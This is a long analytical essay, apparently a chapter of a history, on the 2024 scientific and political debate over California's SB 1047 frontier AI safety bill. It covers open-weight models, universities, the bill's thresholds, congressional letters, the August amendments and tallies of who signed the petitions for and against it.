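The researchers' argument about open models was stronger and did not depend on the switch. They objected that the bill would chill open-source releases and that it had insufficient "near-term carve outs" for open-weight models. A company that keeps its model on its own servers can monitor customers, block dangerous requests and withdraw the model if something goes wrong. It loses these controls once it publishes the weights, and anyone with the skill can then remove the safeguards with further training. The June text still required reasonable assurance about altered copies, so the safest legal course for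 a sufficiently capable model would have been to keep the weights private.

Bengio did not deny this. He wrote that developers of open-source models much more advanced than existing ones would have to do more than forbid illegal activity in their terms of service to comply with the bill. He called himself a lifelong supporter of open source, but did not think it was always good. He wanted a democratic process to weigh the risks against the benefits, rather than leave the decision to the most reckless company. Both sides expected that the law might keep some powerful models closed, which the researchers considered bad for science but Bengio thought could be the right outcome.

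### Universities and the $50,000 laboratory

Li's harshest prediction was that SB 1047 would "deal a death knell to academic AI". She argued that students learn by examining open-weight models and would have less to study if developers stopped releasing them. Universities, she added, already lag far behind companies in data and computing power. She acknowledged that academic models fell below the bill's thresholds, but thought serious public investment in university computing could push them over.

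Li was mainly worried about universities as users of models that somebody else had built, but her critics mostly addressed universities and small companies as developers of models. Marcus wrote that any company able to spend $100 million on training was hardly "little tech", and Bengio and colleagues made the same point about start-ups. Bengio's reply to Li did not discuss universities.

An example shows how the two differ. Suppose a university laboratory downloads an open-weight model and spends $50,000 on computing to fine-tune it for medical research. In August 2024 the bill would have placed no duties on anyone in this situation, because no existing system qualified, as the researcher Lennart Heim had told TIME. The model in this example is therefore a later one, large enough to be covered.

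At the price implied by the bill's thresholds, $50,000 buys about 5 × 10^22 operations. A fine-tuner became a developer only at 3 × 10^25, 600 times as much. Under the June text, the laboratory would therefore have had none of a developer's duties, which included writing a safety protocol, testing the model for dangerous capabilities, building a shutdown capability, hiring an auditor and signing a certificate. Its machines would not have counted as a computing cluster either, because that required 10^20 operations per second, enough to finish the laboratory's whole project in under nine minutes.

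The original developer did have duties that extended to the laboratory's altered copy.

| Original developer's duty in the June text | Did it extend to the laboratory's copy? |
|---|---|
| Write a safety protocol before training | Yes, it had to address altered copies |
| Put reasonable safeguards in place before release | Yes |
| Withhold the model if the risk was unreasonable | Yes, counting what altered copies could do |
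| Make harmful actions traceable to the model | Yes, as far as reasonably possible |
| Protect against theft and tampering | No, the developer did not control the copy |
| Be able to shut the model down | No, for the same reason |
| Report safety incidents within 72 hours | No, for the same reason |

The developer had to meet all its obligations for the laboratory's copy before it released the weights. After that, it had no duty to monitor the copy or shut it down.

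Suppose the fine-tuning happens to remove the model's safeguards, the laboratory posts the result online, and a criminal uses it to attack a power grid. Under SB 1047, the attorney general could have sued the original developer for failing to provide adequate safeguards. The bill would have given no grounds for suing the laboratory, although the victims might have sued it under ordinary injury law. This is a strange result, since it was the laboratory that removed the safeguards. The defence is that only the developer could have kept the weights private, and only it had the money and staff to test for such modifications. But the committee's own staff had doubted that a developer could vouch for every inexpensive modification.

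The August amendments made this example less clear but did not change it much. AGORA, an archive of AI policy documents, reproduces the bill's final wording in its entry *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier AI Act (SB 1047)* (2024). Read literally, that wording made the laboratory's copy neither a covered model nor a derivative, because the fine-tuning cost less than $10 million. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Guide to SB 1047*, read the final bill as treating a fine-tuned model as a derivative until it passed the computing-power threshold, which is the more natural scheme.

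Even the literal reading would have left the original developer with some responsibility. Its protocol would still have had to explain how its tests assessed "post-training modifications", which included fine-tuning at any cost. Critical harms also included those the original model had "materially enabled", which might well cover harm done with an altered copy that had inherited the original's abilities.

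The bill may not have covered some laboratories, however much they spent. A developer had to be a "person", and the definition of that term ended with "any other nongovernmental organization". The University of California is public, so a court might have found that it could not be a developer. Stanford, Li's employer, is a private university and could not have made that argument.

Another change in August could have affected a private university that trained a covered model. Foley & Lardner pointed out in July that the ban on models with unreasonable risks applied to commercial or public use and did not mention private or non-profit use. The final text extended the ban to any purpose beyond training, reasonable evaluation and legal compliance. This amendment made the bill stricter, and it could have applied to research on a dangerous model used only on campus.

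The bill would therefore have placed almost no direct burden on universities until one of them could spend about $30 million, at the price used above, on fine-tuning a covered model, or more than $100 million on training its own. The indirect burden is harder to judge. The bill would not have withdrawn any model that students were already using. If developers had begun to keep their largest models closed, academics would have continued with older or smaller ones while the companies moved ahead. That would have been a real loss, including to safety research, but it would have been gradual, so "death knell" overstates it.

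Li also called for more public investment in AI, but she didn't mention that the bill would have created CalCompute, a public computing cluster. The Senate Judiciary Committee had used her words to support the cluster, and in June Wiener had agreed to work on moving it into the state's university system.

### Whether the threshold was arbitrary

Li called the bill's threshold arbitrary and said it covered models that used a certain amount of computing power *or* cost $100 million to train. The bill required both, so even the better-funded university in her example would have been exempt if its model cost less than $100 million to train.

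Li's opponents defended the cost threshold by pointing to the companies it spared. Bengio and colleagues wrote that such costs were out of reach for all but the largest start-ups, and Bengio concluded that the bill would not hamper small companies. This answers the charge that the law would crush newcomers, but not Li's objection, because a cost threshold can exempt small firms without having any connection to danger.

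The Legislature's own staff partly supported her on that point. The Assembly committee's analysts had conceded that the threshold might catch harmless models and miss dangerous ones, and noted that the European Union had drawn a comparable line at 10^25, ten times lower. The European figure gives some support to the August letter's claim that California's bill was less restrictive, at least in the number of models it covered. It also shows that nobody had derived either number from evidence about the scale at which models become dangerous.

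But most legal thresholds, such as the minimum driving age, are arbitrary in this sense. A threshold can still be useful if it is easy to apply and its mistakes are tolerable, and this one determined only which models a company had to examine. Including a harmless model would have cost its developer millions of dollars in testing and paperwork. Missing a small but dangerous one would have been worse, and the supporters' only good answer was that the computing threshold could be revised from 2027. Li also complained that the bill ignored bias and deepfakes. Models of every size cause those harms, so no threshold could have addressed them, and they needed a different law.

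### State law or federal law

Li wanted "uniform and well-reasoned rules" and warned that the rest of the country would follow California. Bengio took this as a preference for federal legislation, which he said he shared. Li had not quite said so, though it is a natural reading of "uniform".

Bengio and colleagues argued against waiting because Congress was gridlocked. The Supreme Court had also just ended *Chevron* deference, the courts' 40-year-old practice of accepting a federal agency's reasonable interpretation of an unclear law. That made it harder for agencies to regulate AI without new legislation. They considered President Biden's executive order on AI a good start but limited in what it could achieve, and TIME noted that Republicans had pledged to reverse it if they won in November. Lessig told TIME that no place was better suited to an early lead than California, where so many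 of the top AI companies were based.

The four professors also dismissed the threat that companies would leave the state. The bill applied to any developer doing business in California, wherever it had its headquarters, and they thought it absurd to expect large companies to abandon the world's fifth-largest economy over safety tests. This is a good argument, but it strengthens Li's concern. If developers can't avoid the bill by moving, California's legislators are in effect writing rules for developers everywhere, including in places where voters had no say.

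Neither side thought a state law was ideal. They disagreed about what to expect from Washington and whether an imperfect state law was better than nothing in the meantime.

### What kind of disagreement it was

Some of these disputes were about how dangerous the next models would be, others about how to write a good law, and a few about what the bill said. The disputes about what the bill said were the easiest to settle, but they took up a surprising amount of the scientists' attention.

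| Dispute | Kind | What could have settled it |
|---|---|---|
| Is a catastrophe likely within years? | Size of the risk | Evidence from the next generation of models |
| Can tests detect dangerous capabilities? | Size of the risk and design of the law | Comparing test results with what models later proved able to do |
| Should developers answer for misuse by others? | Design of the law | No fact alone; it is partly a question of fairness |
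| Would the law keep powerful models closed, and at what cost to universities? | Design of the law | Developers' decisions under such a law |
| Does the threshold track danger? | Design of the law | Evidence linking computing power to harm |
| Should California wait for Congress? | Design of the law | Whether Congress acted |
| Could a developer have to shut down downloaded copies? | What the bill said | The definition of a full shutdown |
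| Did developers have to foresee every use? | What the bill said | The definition of critical harm |
| Was either threshold enough on its own? | What the bill said | The word "and" |

Li made most of the errors about the bill's text, and Bengio and Marcus corrected her on shutdown and on whether developers had to foresee every use. Opponents contributed to her errors by being slow to update their summaries after the bill was amended. CalChamber, in its article reporting her views and the researchers' statement, still wrote that developers had to make a positive safety determination before training, although the Assembly had removed that provision in June.

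Correcting these errors would not have persuaded Li or the academics. Even without the kill switch, developers might still hesitate to publish the weights of a very capable model. Whether that is acceptable depends on how much harm the model could do, and the scientists had the least evidence on this question. Bengio and colleagues made one of the few claims in the exchange that later events could test when they wrote that rejecting the bill's basic measures would look even more clearly mistaken within a year, once more capable systems were on sale.

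Still, Li and Bengio were closer than their reputations as leaders of opposing camps suggest. Li called legislation critical to the safe advancement of AI and offered to work with Wiener on a better bill. Bengio endorsed her call for a "moonshot mentality" towards AI research and hoped further amendments would meet some of industry's main concerns. Both wanted rules that would strengthen public confidence in AI. The University of California academics quoted by Context Fund left less room for compromise. They called the bill "fundamentally wrongheaded" and doubted both the problem and the methods for measuring it, so amendments were unlikely to satisfy them.

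## August 2024: how Congress and the Legislature used the scientists

Zoe Lofgren of San Jose, the senior Democrat on the House Science Committee, wrote to Wiener on 7 August 2024. Li's article had appeared the day before, and Bengio, Hinton, Lessig and Russell published the August letter on the same day as Lofgren's. Lofgren admitted that members of Congress seldom comment on state bills, but over the next two weeks several other California Democrats in the House joined her. She based her case on published research about AI in general, while Nancy Pelosi, the former Speaker of the House, relied on Li.

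### Lofgren's first letter and Wiener's reply

In her letter (House Science Committee Democrats, 2024), Lofgren contrasted "demonstrable" risks, which were misinformation, discrimination, nonconsensual deepfakes, environmental damage and lost jobs, with "hypothetical existential" ones. She thought SB 1047 largely ignored the demonstrable risks and addressed the hypothetical ones, relying on a science that was "still in its infancy". She asked the Legislature to put the bill aside for further study.

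Lofgren's four footnotes cited an academic paper, a federal report on open-weight models, a Google blog post on the design behind today's language models, and a news story about Meta withholding some models from Europe. By her account, the federal report advised the government to monitor open-weight models but not to restrict them yet. Only the academic paper dealt with her main scientific claim, that there was little evidence of advanced models causing mass casualties or producing weapons.

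*On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, by Kapoor, Bommasani and 23 colleagues (2024), examined "marginal risk", the danger that open-weight models add to what people can already do with closed models, web searches and older tools. It listed six things a study of misuse should cover, such as existing defences and how easily society could build new ones, and compared earlier studies of seven kinds of misuse with the list. Most of those studies had not clearly assessed the marginal risk, so Kapoor and colleagues concluded that the research was insufficient to characterise it.

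The paper by Kapoor and colleagues supports Lofgren's claim only in part. They reported a lack of evidence about the risk, which does not show that the risk was low. They wrote that the gaps in earlier studies did not make those studies wrong, and they expected the risk to change as models improved. They also set aside scenarios in which AI takes over. SB 1047 applied to closed models as well as open ones, and to models larger than any that existed when they wrote.

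The paper also complicates Lofgren's defence of open release. One of its clearest cases of demonstrated harm was nonconsensual sexual imagery of real people, which Lofgren had also listed. People were making it with open-weight models, and Kapoor and colleagues thought it generally infeasible to stop those models from spreading.

Lofgren also claimed that the bill would let developers turn off an AI system at any time, so no entrepreneur would build a product on one. Li had made the same mistake a day earlier. Lofgren did not cite her, and opponents had been talking about a "kill switch" for months, so neither necessarily took it from the other.

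In *Response to Your Letter Regarding California Senate Bill 1047*, Wiener (2024) corrected her on 11 August, disputing the word "hypothetical". He did not mention Hinton or Bengio. He cited Kevin Esvelt, a biologist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, who expected that advanced models would soon be able to create new pathogens. He added that OpenAI and Anthropic had named weapons of mass destruction as a potential threat from their models, and that the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a federal agency, recommended testing for that threat.

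Esvelt was a sensible choice of expert, since a biologist can judge better than a computer scientist what it takes to make a pathogen. But his opinion was also a forecast, and Wiener's sources for the biological threat were mainly newspaper reports and company documents. He cited no experiment comparing people using a model with people using the internet, which is the comparison Kapoor and colleagues wanted.

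Wiener also wrote that existential risks of the "Terminator" kind were not the focus of the bill. In April the Senate Judiciary Committee had defended the bill with the 2023 statement on extinction, so the case for it had shifted towards pathogens and attacks on power grids or banks. This partly answered Lofgren's complaint about existential risks. Wiener answered her point about missing standards by saying that legislators who waited until standards were completely clear would never pass a law.

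### The eight House Democrats and Pelosi

On 15 August Lofgren and seven colleagues asked Newsom to veto the bill. Roll Call's *Members of Congress pushed back on California’s AI bill* (2024) named the others as Anna Eshoo, Ro Khanna, Scott Peters, Tony Cárdenas, Ami Bera, Nanette Barragán and Lou Correa. They repeated that the methods for understanding and reducing AI risks were in their infancy. In a slight change, they added misuse to their description of the bill's targets, which became "extreme misuse scenarios and hypothetical existential risks". A terrorist who uses a model to make a pathogen is an extreme case of misuse but need not threaten human survival, so the members could no longer dismiss the bill as being about existential risk alone.

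They also argued that developers could not fully control how people used their products, and that trying to certify outcomes might undermine users' privacy. The privacy concern is reasonable for closed models, which a company can police only by monitoring how customers use them. Open-weight models present a different problem, because their developers cannot monitor use at all.

*Members of U.S. Congress Urge Veto of California AI Bill*, a *San Francisco Chronicle* report that Government Technology ran under that title, noted that the members seemed to echo Meta and venture capitalists such as Marc Andreessen. They also sounded like the academics who opposed the bill. These similarities do not show where the members got their arguments, and Lofgren later gave much of the credit to her committee's staff of scientists, engineers and lawyers.

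Pelosi (2024) followed on 16 August with *Pelosi Statement in Opposition to California Senate Bill 1047*. She called the bill "well-intentioned but ill informed" and pointed to both letters from her colleagues. For a better path, she referred "interested parties" to Li, who she said was widely regarded as California's top AI academic, and linked to Li's *Fortune* article.

A politician can reasonably trust a leading researcher on a technical subject, but researchers of similar or greater standing had taken the other side, so Li's reputation could not settle the matter. The article Pelosi recommended was also out of date on the shutdown requirement. Li was reportedly developing a start-up, which did not make her wrong but was relevant to whether she was a neutral guide.

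Pelosi's motives also came under suspicion. Politico reported that Wiener might run against Pelosi's daughter Christine for Pelosi's seat. In KQED's *Pelosi Blasts California AI Bill Heading to Newsom’s Desk as ‘Ill-Informed’*, Pelosi denied that elections had anything to do with her position.

### The letter to Speaker Rivas

Lofgren and Eshoo (2024) wrote to Robert Rivas, the Speaker of the Assembly, on 19 August, after the Appropriations Committee had approved the amendments. They still wanted the Assembly to reject the bill, although they thanked Wiener for "great improvements", praised the new public reporting requirements, and supported the whistleblower protections and the public computing cluster.

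This letter relied more on research than the first. Lofgren and Eshoo cited testimony that the linguist Emily Bender had given to the Science Committee, a workshop paper by Raji and Dobbe, the analysis of emergent abilities by Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo, a joint statement on openness hosted by Mozilla, and a *Nature* article about AI in health care. The remaining footnotes cited two news reports and their own earlier letter. All the expert sources predated the bill. Bender testified in October 2023, almost four months before Wiener introduced it, so she could have contradicted its assumptions, as Lofgren and Eshoo said she did, but not assessed its provisions.

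They used two of these papers to show "significant disagreement" among AI safety researchers about scope, taxonomies and definitions. In *Concrete Problems in AI Safety, Revisited*, Raji and Dobbe (2024) had compared three problems from an influential 2016 list of technical safety problems with real failures. One failure was IBM's Watson cancer adviser. A Houston hospital spent $62 million on it, but no doctor trusted it enough to use it on patients. Raji and Dobbe concluded that the list was too narrow, because the failures came from how companies and users behaved around the software as well as from the software itself.

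That is a disagreement about scope, so the citation is accurate but incomplete. Raji and Dobbe wanted safety researchers to consider more kinds of harm, and they did not argue against legislation. They doubted that Netflix would have compromised as willingly over its customers' privacy without legal liability. In another of their cases, federal investigators blamed a fatal crash on Uber's "inadequate safety culture", because managers could check on their test drivers but rarely did. SB 1047's annual audits were meant to catch such neglect. Dobbe (2025), in *AI Safety is Stuck in Technical Terms*, counts parts of the European Union's AI Act among the policies his research has informed.

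Raji and Dobbe offered Lofgren and Eshoo a more useful argument, that researchers should check safety problems against real cases because a speculative model "can only go so far". This argument is close to Lofgren's preference for demonstrable risks, but the letter to Rivas did not mention it.

The other citation was less accurate. Lofgren and Eshoo wrote that a statistical analysis had "debunked" a report that found "emergent capabilities" and "sparks of artificial general intelligence" in language models. In *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, Wei, Tay and colleagues (2022) had defined an ability as emergent if it appears in larger models but not in smaller ones, and so could not be predicted by extrapolating from the smaller ones. In *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023) attributed many of these jumps in ability to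 how the tests were scored.

Suppose a model has to give a five-digit answer and gets each digit right with probability p. If the errors are independent, the chance that the whole answer is right is p^5. When p rises from 0.5 to 0.9, that chance rises from 3 to 59 percent. Schaeffer and colleagues found this pattern when they gave arithmetic problems to GPT-3 models of different sizes. Performance jumped under all-or-nothing marking but improved smoothly when they gave partial credit. In a large collection of tests called BIG-Bench, more than 92 percent of the reported emergent abilities appeared under two scoring methods.

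The phrase about "sparks" comes from a different report, by Microsoft researchers, on GPT-4, which Schaeffer and colleagues did not examine. "Debunked" is also too strong, because they stressed that they were not claiming language models could never show emergent abilities. Lofgren and Eshoo had some excuse for reading the paper that way, since Schaeffer had told Stanford HAI, Li's own institute, that the mirage existed only because of the choice of metric.

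Even an accurate summary would have helped the bill's opponents only a little. If performance improves predictably with scale, Wiener's April argument for a threshold based on computing power is stronger. All-or-nothing marking may also be the right way to measure some dangers, because instructions for a weapon may be useless if one step is wrong. A model's value to an attacker could therefore rise suddenly even while its average accuracy rises smoothly.

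### From disagreement to "a lack of evidentiary basis"

Lofgren and Eshoo argued that safety tests and standards were underdeveloped and that researchers disagreed about the basic terms. They therefore concluded that there was "a lack of evidentiary basis" for such a restrictive law.

The disagreement about terms does little to support this conclusion. Investigators can agree on what happened in a car crash and still argue about whether to call it a failure of software or of management. The same reasoning would count against laws that Lofgren favoured, because researchers also disagree about how to define misinformation and algorithmic discrimination, both of which she listed as demonstrable risks.

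The lack of an agreed way to test for dangerous capabilities is a better argument. Without one, a developer cannot be sure that it has complied with the law, and a court has little to judge it by. This matters more as the penalties get harsher. But a company can publish its safety plan, report a theft of its model or refrain from punishing a whistleblower without any settled science of testing. Lofgren and Eshoo themselves expected the reporting requirements to shed light on the "true risks" of frontier models. Their argument therefore supports a narrower bill better than it supports having no bill.

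After the veto, the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation asked the House members who had wanted it to enact nationally the provisions they had said they supported, according to MacKenzie's *ARI Urges California Members to Lead on AI Following SB 1047 Veto*. Lofgren kept to her general standard, writing in House Science Committee Democrats' *Ranking Member Lofgren Commends Governor Newsom for Veto* (2024) that any framework for AI risk should rest on "empirical data".

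Lofgren and Eshoo had not applied that standard to their own economic predictions. They warned that the bill could push innovation out of California and entrench the largest companies, but estimated neither effect. Lofgren's best evidence in the first letter was Meta's decision to withhold some models from Europe, a real case that concerned different laws. Both sides were missing evidence, and legislators still had to decide whether it would be worse to pass the bill mistakenly or to reject it mistakenly.

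Lofgren and Eshoo did propose another way to deal with chemical, biological and nuclear weapons, through federal control of the physical tools needed to make them. Kapoor and colleagues lend this some support. They cited two studies in which language models did not significantly improve access to the information needed for a biological attack, compared with the internet, and suggested that it might be better to intervene at later steps. But controls on physical tools would not address cyberattacks.

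Encode Justice, one of the bill's sponsors, had meanwhile answered Pelosi and the eight House Democrats, whose letter of 15 August had made much the same argument about immature science. In *Setting the Record Straight*, Sunny Gandhi, the group's vice president for political affairs, wrote that society should not wait for perfect information before reducing a risk. He argued that the bill would encourage companies to improve their safety work, and that it required only reasonable care of a kind that leading developers had already promised. Lofgren and Eshoo were not demanding perfect information, so part of his reply addressed a weaker argument than theirs. But his point about incentives is a good one, because the science of testing will probably mature more slowly if nobody is obliged to test.

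Gandhi was also right that the bill did not make NIST's guidance compulsory. The reply was less careful about the evidence of danger. Gandhi wrote that AI systems had already given "practical assistance" with acquiring biological weapons, but did not say whether this went beyond what a search engine offers. SB 1047 drew a similar distinction by excluding harms from information that an ordinary person could reasonably find elsewhere.

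Gandhi quoted AnnaLee Saxenian, a Berkeley professor who studies regional economies and Silicon Valley in particular, on whether companies would leave California. Saxenian did not expect reasonable regulation with a small compliance burden to drive the industry away, and her expertise was more relevant to that question than that of anyone the House members had named. But on AI itself Gandhi relied on reputation, telling the House members to listen first to the experts who had laid the field's foundations. Those experts included Bengio and Hinton, but also LeCun, who opposed the bill.

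### How Wiener's office presented Hinton and Bengio

Senator Scott Wiener's office used the two scientists much as Pelosi used Li, whom her statement had called the "Godmother of AI". In February his office had introduced them as the two most cited machine learning researchers in the world. When the Assembly passed the bill on 28 August, his office called them the "top two most cited AI researchers of all time" and the "Godfathers of AI".

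Citation counts measure how much other researchers have used someone's work. They are good evidence that Hinton and Bengio understand neural networks, but weaker evidence that the two can forecast a cyberattack or draft a liability rule. Wiener had turned to other experts in his reply to Lofgren, where he had to argue about evidence. The press release, which was for a wider audience, gave no scientific reason to think the models were dangerous.

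The office also reused old material. Hinton's quotation, which called for "real teeth", closely matched his statement from February, although the Legislature had since removed the new regulator from the bill and limited the main penalty. Hinton had signed the August letter three weeks earlier, so there is no reason to think he had changed his mind, but he had signed it before the latest amendments. The office wrote in the release that Bengio had published an article in *Fortune* "today". The article had appeared on 15 August, so the office had probably copied the passage from an earlier release.

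*Fortune* had disclosed that Wiener's office facilitated Bengio's article. The office could then cite the article as a scientist's support without mentioning its own part in getting it published. Both the article and the press release were therefore partly products of the senator's campaign. Bengio had been calling for such laws before the bill existed, so the office's help does not mean that he wrote what he was told.

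### The business coalition's academic source

Business opponents could now cite members of Congress as well as scientists. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce, in *Newsom Letter SB 1047*, cited Lofgren's first letter and Khanna's 13 August statement. On 27 August, a coalition of eight groups, including R Street and Chamber of Progress, asked Newsom to veto the bill in a letter that NetChoice (2024) published with its footnotes. The coalition quoted the eight House Democrats on the difficulty of controlling users and called the harms in the bill "entirely theoretical".

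As proof, the coalition said the "latest independent academic research" had found that language models cannot learn independently or acquire new skills, and so pose no existential threat to humanity. Its footnote cited a summary on the news site ScienceDaily, not the study. More importantly, the finding was irrelevant to most of the bill. A criminal can misuse a model that learns nothing new after its release, and the bill would have counted a cyberattack that caused half a billion dollars of damage as a critical harm, even if it didn't threaten humanity's survival.

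The coalition also told Newsom that academics from world-leading universities opposed the bill. The claim was true, but its source was an analysis by Context Fund, one of the eight signatories. The academics' own statement would have been better evidence. Chamber of Progress had dismissed the bill as "speculative fiction" in March. By 28 August, its *Tech Coalition Urges Newsom to Veto AI Bill* (2024) could cite Pelosi, members of the state's congressional delegation and "national AI leaders".

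### Whom the August amendments answered

Wiener said he had revised the bill after hearing from leaders in industry, academia and the public sector. Press reports tied most of the specific changes to companies. Government Technology and Consumer Watchdog's *CA AI Bills Get Watered Down As They Move to Senate Floor* both credited Anthropic's suggestions. The table compares the main changes with the objections Li and the academics had raised.

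| Change in August | Who had pressed for it | Did it meet an objection from Li or the academics? |
|---|---|---|
| No Frontier Model Division | Anthropic | Not one of their main objections |
| Main civil penalty only after harm or an imminent threat | Anthropic | Partly, by reducing the developer's legal risk |
| No perjury clause | Garry Tan and other start-up investors and founders | Not one of their main objections |
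| $10 million threshold for fine-tuning | Tan and his allies | Partly, for people who modify models but not for those who release them |
| No need to specify tests before training | Anthropic, which had asked for less rigid rules | Yes, the objection to forecasting |
| Shutdown only of models the developer controls | Open-weight developers, who had won most of this in June | Yes, Li's complaint about the "kill switch" |

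The timing also suggests that companies had more influence. Anthropic set out its conditions in July, while Li's article and the researchers' statement appeared only days before the committee adopted the amendments. Anthropic could also offer something in return. Brice (2024) reported in *Landmark bill aimed at reducing AI’s potentially catastrophic danger* that after Wiener made the changes, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, told Newsom that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs. OpenAI still opposed the bill.

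The scientists' central objection still applied, because developers would have had to consider what strangers might do with a published model, which could have discouraged open release. Speaking to KQED after the Assembly vote, Ng repeated his objections and added that if researchers had fewer open models to study, they would find fewer problems and AI would become less safe.

Wiener gave KQED another reason for the changes. California had a large budget deficit, and he had made the changes in large part to improve the bill's chances with legislators and Newsom. The deficit would particularly help explain the removal of the Frontier Model Division, since a new state agency costs money.

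## September 2024: the petitions to Governor Newsom and who signed them

After both houses passed SB 1047, Governor Newsom had until 30 September to sign or veto it. Academics published a letter supporting the bill in the first week of September, and current and former employees of AI companies published another on 9 September. Opponents gathered signatures online for a veto petition headed by Ion Stoica. Bengio, Li and others had already made most of the arguments in August, so the new letters and petition mainly showed Newsom how many people agreed with each side and who they were.

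### What the signers wrote

The veto petition, *Open Letter*, is a few sentences long. Its signers said they favoured thoughtful regulation that was "grounded in evidence" and made AI safer. They argued that SB 1047 fell short because it would stifle open-source AI and discourage investment and small businesses, but they gave no evidence for these predictions.

Andreessen Horowitz, a venture capital firm that campaigned against the bill, had published its own open letter by mid-July. The petition's main sentence shares 26 consecutive words, including "a downstream chilling effect", with a sentence Goldman quoted from that letter. Whoever drafted the petition probably copied the firm's letter, unless both came from an earlier text. The professors who signed may have agreed with every word, but the petition Newsom received was not an independently written scientific opinion.

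Some signers made better arguments in the personal messages they attached. Neil Chilson of the Abundance Institute, a think tank, argued that a "reasonable care" standard would freeze safety practice in its current state. He said a developer's safest legal course would be to copy the others, so they would all share any flaw in the common method. The worry had some basis, because courts would have compared developers' safety plans. But that comparison was only one of several factors, so imitation alone would have been a weak defence.

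Axios' *Employees at top AI firms back California's AI bill* reports that the supporting academics, including Lawrence Lessig, called the bill a "solid step forward" but admitted that it did not address every risk. That admission was compatible with Li's complaint about the bill's priorities.

The employees wrote that the most powerful models "may soon pose severe risks", such as wider access to biological weapons and cyberattacks on critical infrastructure. This was more cautious than the August letter, which had called such risks probable. The employees also said companies could feasibly test for severe harms and put reasonable safeguards in place. Those who had worked on such tests were well placed to judge this. The bill's scientific supporters had hardly defended the tests in August. However, the passages that Axios quoted contain no test results.

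### Counting the veto petition

The veto petition has 228 numbered entries from 224 people. Ron Williams, Bryan Vann and Dean Gebert of the software company Kindo, and Mike Maples of the venture firm Floodgate, each signed twice.

The table puts each signatory in one category, based on the job title they typed. Faculty means lecturers and professors of any rank. Anyone with "founder" in their title counts as a founder, even if they were also a chief executive. Investors are people who called themselves investors, or partners or managing directors of an investment firm.

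| Category | People | Share of 224 |
|---|---|---|
| Faculty | 10 | 4% |
| Students | 8 | 4% |
| Founders | 49 | 22% |
| Other chief executives | 30 | 13% |
| Investors | 11 | 5% |
| Everyone else, including engineers, company researchers and policy staff | 116 | 52% |

Founders and investors outnumbered faculty six to one. Six of the ten faculty members worked in California: Stoica, Joseph Gonzalez and Matei Zaharia at Berkeley, Surya Ganguli at Stanford, William Wang at Santa Barbara and Xin Eric Wang at Santa Cruz. The others were Yann LeCun and Julian Togelius of New York University, Zhiyu Chen of the University of Texas at Dallas and Keegan McBride of the Oxford Internet Institute.

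Sorting signatories by the affiliations they gave undercounts business interests. Stoica and Zaharia co-founded Databricks and LeCun worked for Meta, but all three count as faculty because they gave only their university posts. Sundeep Peechu of the venture firm Felicis signed as a "Concerned Citizen" and is counted under "everyone else".

Counting only faculty also understates the scientific expertise on the list. Łukasz Kaiser of OpenAI, who co-invented the transformer design behind today's language models, is under "everyone else". Robin Rombach, who helped develop the image generator Stable Diffusion, appears as a chief executive.

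Many of the signers were colleagues. Seven worked for Rombach's company, Black Forest Labs, six for Kindo and five for the Abundance Institute. Together, these 18 were nearly twice as many as the signers from all the universities' faculties. Colleagues may have persuaded one another to sign, so their signatures are weaker evidence than 18 separate judgements would be.

The organisers do not seem to have checked the entries closely. One man gave his job title as "Keep California competitive", five people gave only one name, and 12 of the messages to Newsom are unedited placeholder text. The page's last update is dated 16 September 2023, almost five months before Wiener introduced the bill, so the year must be a slip for 2024.

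### Counting the supporters

Axios counted around 120 signers of the employees' letter, while Tech.co's *AI Workers Rebel Against Employers to Back Safety Bill* gave 113. The list may have grown during the day, or Axios may have rounded up. Tech.co took its breakdown from the *San Francisco Standard*, which found that 37 signers worked for companies opposing the bill: 19 at Google DeepMind, 15 at OpenAI and three at Meta. About a third of the signers were therefore publicly disagreeing with their current employer, although some signed anonymously.

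These reports sorted signers by employer, so they cannot be used to count faculty, founders and investors in the same way. The signers they named included Geoffrey Hinton, an emeritus professor formerly of Google, and Chris Olah, a co-founder of Anthropic. Not all signers were scientists. Rob Keele, for example, was head of legal at xAI, Elon Musk's AI company.

A few employees of the same companies signed the veto petition. Three signers listed Meta as their employer, or four if LeCun is counted, compared with three on the supporting letter. One listed OpenAI and one listed Google, so at both of those companies more employees publicly supported the bill than opposed it. But employees who agreed with their company had less reason to sign, since it was already arguing against the bill.

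The number of people who signed the academics' letter is less clear, because Axios named only Lessig and gave no total. After the veto, the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, Encode Justice and Economic Security California Action said that more than 70 academic researchers, including Bengio and Hinton, had supported the bill. They did not say whether these were the September signers or everyone who had backed the bill since February. They may also have counted students as academic researchers.

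On the other side, Context Fund had counted 64 academics among the signers of the open letter it quoted in August. The two totals are close, so neither camp had an obvious majority among the academics who signed. Neither total comes with a reliable breakdown by rank.

### What the numbers show about the field

A petition circulates through its organisers' contacts, and only people who agree with it sign. Nobody knows how many others saw this one and declined, so its 224 signatures cannot establish whether most AI researchers supported a veto or very few did.

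The lists can disprove claims of unanimity. Ten faculty members on a petition show that opposition to the bill was not limited to businesses, despite the impression left by the spring committee analyses. The 37 signatures from Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Meta show that those companies did not speak for all their staff.

People on both sides used the numbers more loosely. The newsletter From the New World described open letters against the bill from academics and start-up founders, with "hundreds of signatories". That is accurate for the letters taken together, but it omits that founders far outnumbered faculty on the veto petition. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson claimed in *In Support of SB 1047* that "hundreds of the top scientific experts" supported the bill. After the veto, the sponsors counted just over 70 academics and 120 employees, with Hinton in both groups, and few people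 would call all of them top experts.

Adding up the letters' signatures would count some people more than once. Lessig and Hinton both signed the August letter and another in September. Todd O'Boyle of Chamber of Progress and Chris Lengerich of Context Fund signed the veto petition after their organisations had joined the coalition letter of 27 August. The petition's 228 entries include neither Li nor Andrew Ng, two of the bill's best-known scientific opponents.

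One petition endorsed thoughtful regulation, but people signed it for different reasons. Zachary Kallenborn, a fellow at a security think tank, told Newsom that AI risks were "worth worry" but needed to be better understood before California regulated. Another signer wanted less regulation of everything in California, and a third predicted that the panic over AI would look silly by 2028.

Loyalty may also have influenced who signed. After the veto, the law professor Kevin Frazier told the Lawfare podcast that SB 1047 had become a "litmus test" for belonging to the AI safety community. If so, some people may have signed to show their loyalty, and some doubters may have kept quiet. Some of the bill's former opponents supported another safety proposal in 2025, for voluntary AI testing in California, according to Politico's *Voluntary AI rules are getting critics to yes*.

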